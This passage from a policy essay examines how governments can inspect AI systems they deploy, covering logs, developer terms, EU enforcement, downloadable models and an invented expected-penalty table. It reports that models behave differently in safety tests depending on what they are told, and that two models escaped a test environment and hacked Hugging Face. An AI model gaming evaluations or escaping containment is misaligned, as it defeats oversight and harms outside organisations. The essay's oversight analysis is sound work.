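Models do not always behave better when somebody is watching. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose moved scores substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved them substantially in the other. Hsu and Arnesen work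 for OpenAI, which benefits if its models turn out to be safer than their test scores suggest. Even so, any supplier that knew what the inspector was looking for could probably raise its score by adding a hint to the system's instructions.

Many of the systems that governments use on the public are too simple to behave differently when inspected. Kenya's premium formula gives the same answer to an inspector as to a family. For systems that do contain a language model, such as Albania's Diella, inspectors can make tests more realistic, and AISI has built a tool that imitates real working conditions for this purpose. A more reliable method is to check a random sample of real decisions that the supplier did not know anyone would examine, as the engineering colleges did with chimney readings in Gujarat. The inspector would then need legal access to personal data.

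### Where software is easier to inspect

An audit of one Indonesian village cost $335, and auditing the next cost about as much. With software, most of the cost is in writing the test. Running it again costs little more than the computing time, so an inspector could repeat it every week. AISI has released part of its testing software for anyone to use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that their assessments in Africa, Asia and the Pacific were small and had modest budgets, and that each left templates that made the next cheaper. Eticas sells such work, so its view of the price may be optimistic. Somebody also still has to pay for the first good test in Swahili or Bangla.

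A tester can also work from another city or country, away from local pressure and without a travel budget that a patron could cut. A second team could rerun the same test as a back-check at almost no cost, so a false report would be easy to expose. All of this requires a right of access, which Amnesty International lacked in Telangana and which the mandate has to grant in advance.

Many offices run identical copies of an AI system, so a fault in one copy is a fault in all of them. An inspector who finds one bad clinic learns little about other clinics.

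Software can also record every decision it makes, whereas nobody can look up how much gravel went into each metre of a road. The group LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments under India's rural employment programme and showed how delays and rejections differed by caste. Search records exposed the misuse of facial recognition in Buenos Aires. Logs are only useful if an agency cannot edit or delete them before an investigator arrives, so a mandate should require the agency to send a copy to someone outside it. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and the organisations using them to store those logs for at least six months. Brazil's auditors looked back three or four years, so six months would be too short for them.

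### Moving the duty to the developer

If local enforcement is weak, a government could try to rely on the companies that build the models. A few developers supply many countries, and ministers in countries such as Albania and Kenya do not appoint their staff.

Developers already set conditions through their terms of use. In October 2025 OpenAI's usage policies barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including insurance, migration and essential government services. A developer can close the account of a customer who breaks such a rule, much as the clothing companies in Bangladesh could stop ordering from a dangerous factory. But the developer loses income each time it closes an account, and it can change its terms or waive them for a large customer. It also sees only the queries that reach its servers, and some business customers have the developer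 agree not to keep those queries.

Public law can be firmer. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and restrict access to them, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. The rules also cover companies outside Europe that supply the European market, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

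The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the riskiest models, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. In the OpenAI case, two models had escaped from a test environment in July and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. One of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape in this way, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement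 starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

A country benefits from this work if it uses the same model that the EU has examined. Anyone may complain to the AI Office, and firms that build on a model can report a developer that has not given them proper documentation. But the Office enforces duties under EU law, which do not include protecting a family in Nairobi from being overcharged for health insurance. The Act's separate high-risk rules do cover systems that set health insurance prices, but not a system that Kenya buys and uses only within its borders. The EU has delayed those rules until December 2027.

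Developers' home governments have even less reason to inspect these systems. Most leading developers are American or Chinese. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, but it mainly addresses catastrophic risks. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the AI safety institutes in the international network were set up to study frontier models rather than systems already in use. Only two of the network's eleven members, Kenya and Singapore, are from the regions the two researchers studied.

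Even a good developer-level test has limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses risks that arise earlier or depend on the controls around the model. It proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo is itself moving towards this role. The proposal also carries a risk that Tirole would recognise, because evaluators who work inside a company for years have time to befriend its staff.

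### What deploying states can enforce

States that deploy AI may have more power than the size of the developers suggests. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that building a leading model takes extraordinary resources, while adapting one to a particular use takes about as many as ordinary software development. They therefore expect many local firms to adapt models. A regulator can punish these firms without foreign help and does not have to compete with a few very rich companies for staff, and the firms' rivals have a reason to report violations. The three concede that small states will struggle to enforce rules against developers, and recommend that these states work together on international technical standards, where each country's standards body usually has one vote.

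The argument depends on competition, and Hacker and colleagues say that states should above all prevent a few firms from dominating the market. Patronage weakens competition because direct awards and rigged tenders keep rivals out. The user is also often the government itself, which a regulator may be even less willing to punish than a friendly firm. But the local user has an address, a budget and officials whom a court can summon, while a foreign developer may have none of these in the country.

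### Downloadable models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer then cannot see what those users ask the model or cut off their access. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid military use, but in 2024 it emerged that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of them, which Meta said was unauthorised.

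A supplier whose account is closed can switch to a downloadable model, so terms of use mostly restrain suppliers that do not want the trouble of switching. EU law only partly closes this gap. The AI Act exempts developers of openly licensed models from some documentation duties unless the models pose systemic risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than most local adaptations need.

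Downloadable models make local inspection easier. Nobody abroad can change a copy that runs on the ministry's own server, and an inspector can take an identical copy away and test it without asking the developer. A government that relies on its own inspectors may therefore prefer downloadable models, while one that relies on the developer should avoid them.

### What a developer's test cannot catch

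Many harmful systems have no foreign developer. Kenya's premium formula, for example, can run in any statistics program, and its faults came from local data and decisions.

An outside developer can test only what it supplies. OpenAI could test the model behind Diella, but Albania's IT agency wrote the scripts that guide the answers. Even if the facial recognition system in Buenos Aires had matched every face correctly, its users would still have searched for thousands of people who were not fugitives. In Rwanda, Eticas's assessors advised a landslide warning project to add data on population and construction, because the historical records did not show who was now exposed. Even an accurate warning would be useless unless somebody relayed it to the village. Developers can look for general faults, such as a model that is easy to trick into giving dangerous medical advice, and pass on what they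 find, but the local data and the local use still need to be tested locally.

### Which term each difference changes

For AI, the enforcement condition needs one more term, q, the chance that an inspector who looks for a fault finds it. Engineers digging up a road could assume q was close to 1. The expected penalty is then p × q × d × s × F, where p, d and s are still the chances of inspection, honest reporting and punishment.

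| Difference from a road or a clinic | Main effect |
|---|---|
| The system changes after approval | Lowers p, because the inspector has not seen the version in use |
| Harm is spread over many decisions | Lowers q |
| The supplier and its records are abroad | Lowers q and s |
| Few local people can test AI | Lowers p and q |
| The model recognises tests | Lowers q |
| Tests are cheap to repeat from anywhere | Raises p, and raises d through back-checks |
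| Decisions leave logs | Raises q |
| A few developers supply many countries | Adds a penalty that local politicians do not control |

The supplier in the earlier example saves 200,000 by skipping the tests and faces a fine of 1,000,000. These figures, like the others, are invented.

| | p | q | d | s | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road or clinic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 320,000 |
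| AI system, one test before approval | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 60,000 |
| AI system, frequent remote tests, back-checks and logs | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 340,000 |
| The same, but a patron protects the supplier | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 170,000 |

A government that inspects AI as it would a building, once and before opening, deters almost nobody from cheating. Frequent testing more than makes up for the difficulties of inspecting AI, but when a patron steps in, the supplier cheats again. Suppose the supplier uses a foreign developer's model, and the developer has a 10 percent chance of noticing the cheating and closing the account. If losing access would cost the supplier another 1,000,000, the expected cost of cheating rises by 100,000, from 170,000 to 270,000, and the supplier runs the tests. If it can switch to a downloadable model at little cost, the expected cost falls back to 170,000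 and it skips the tests.
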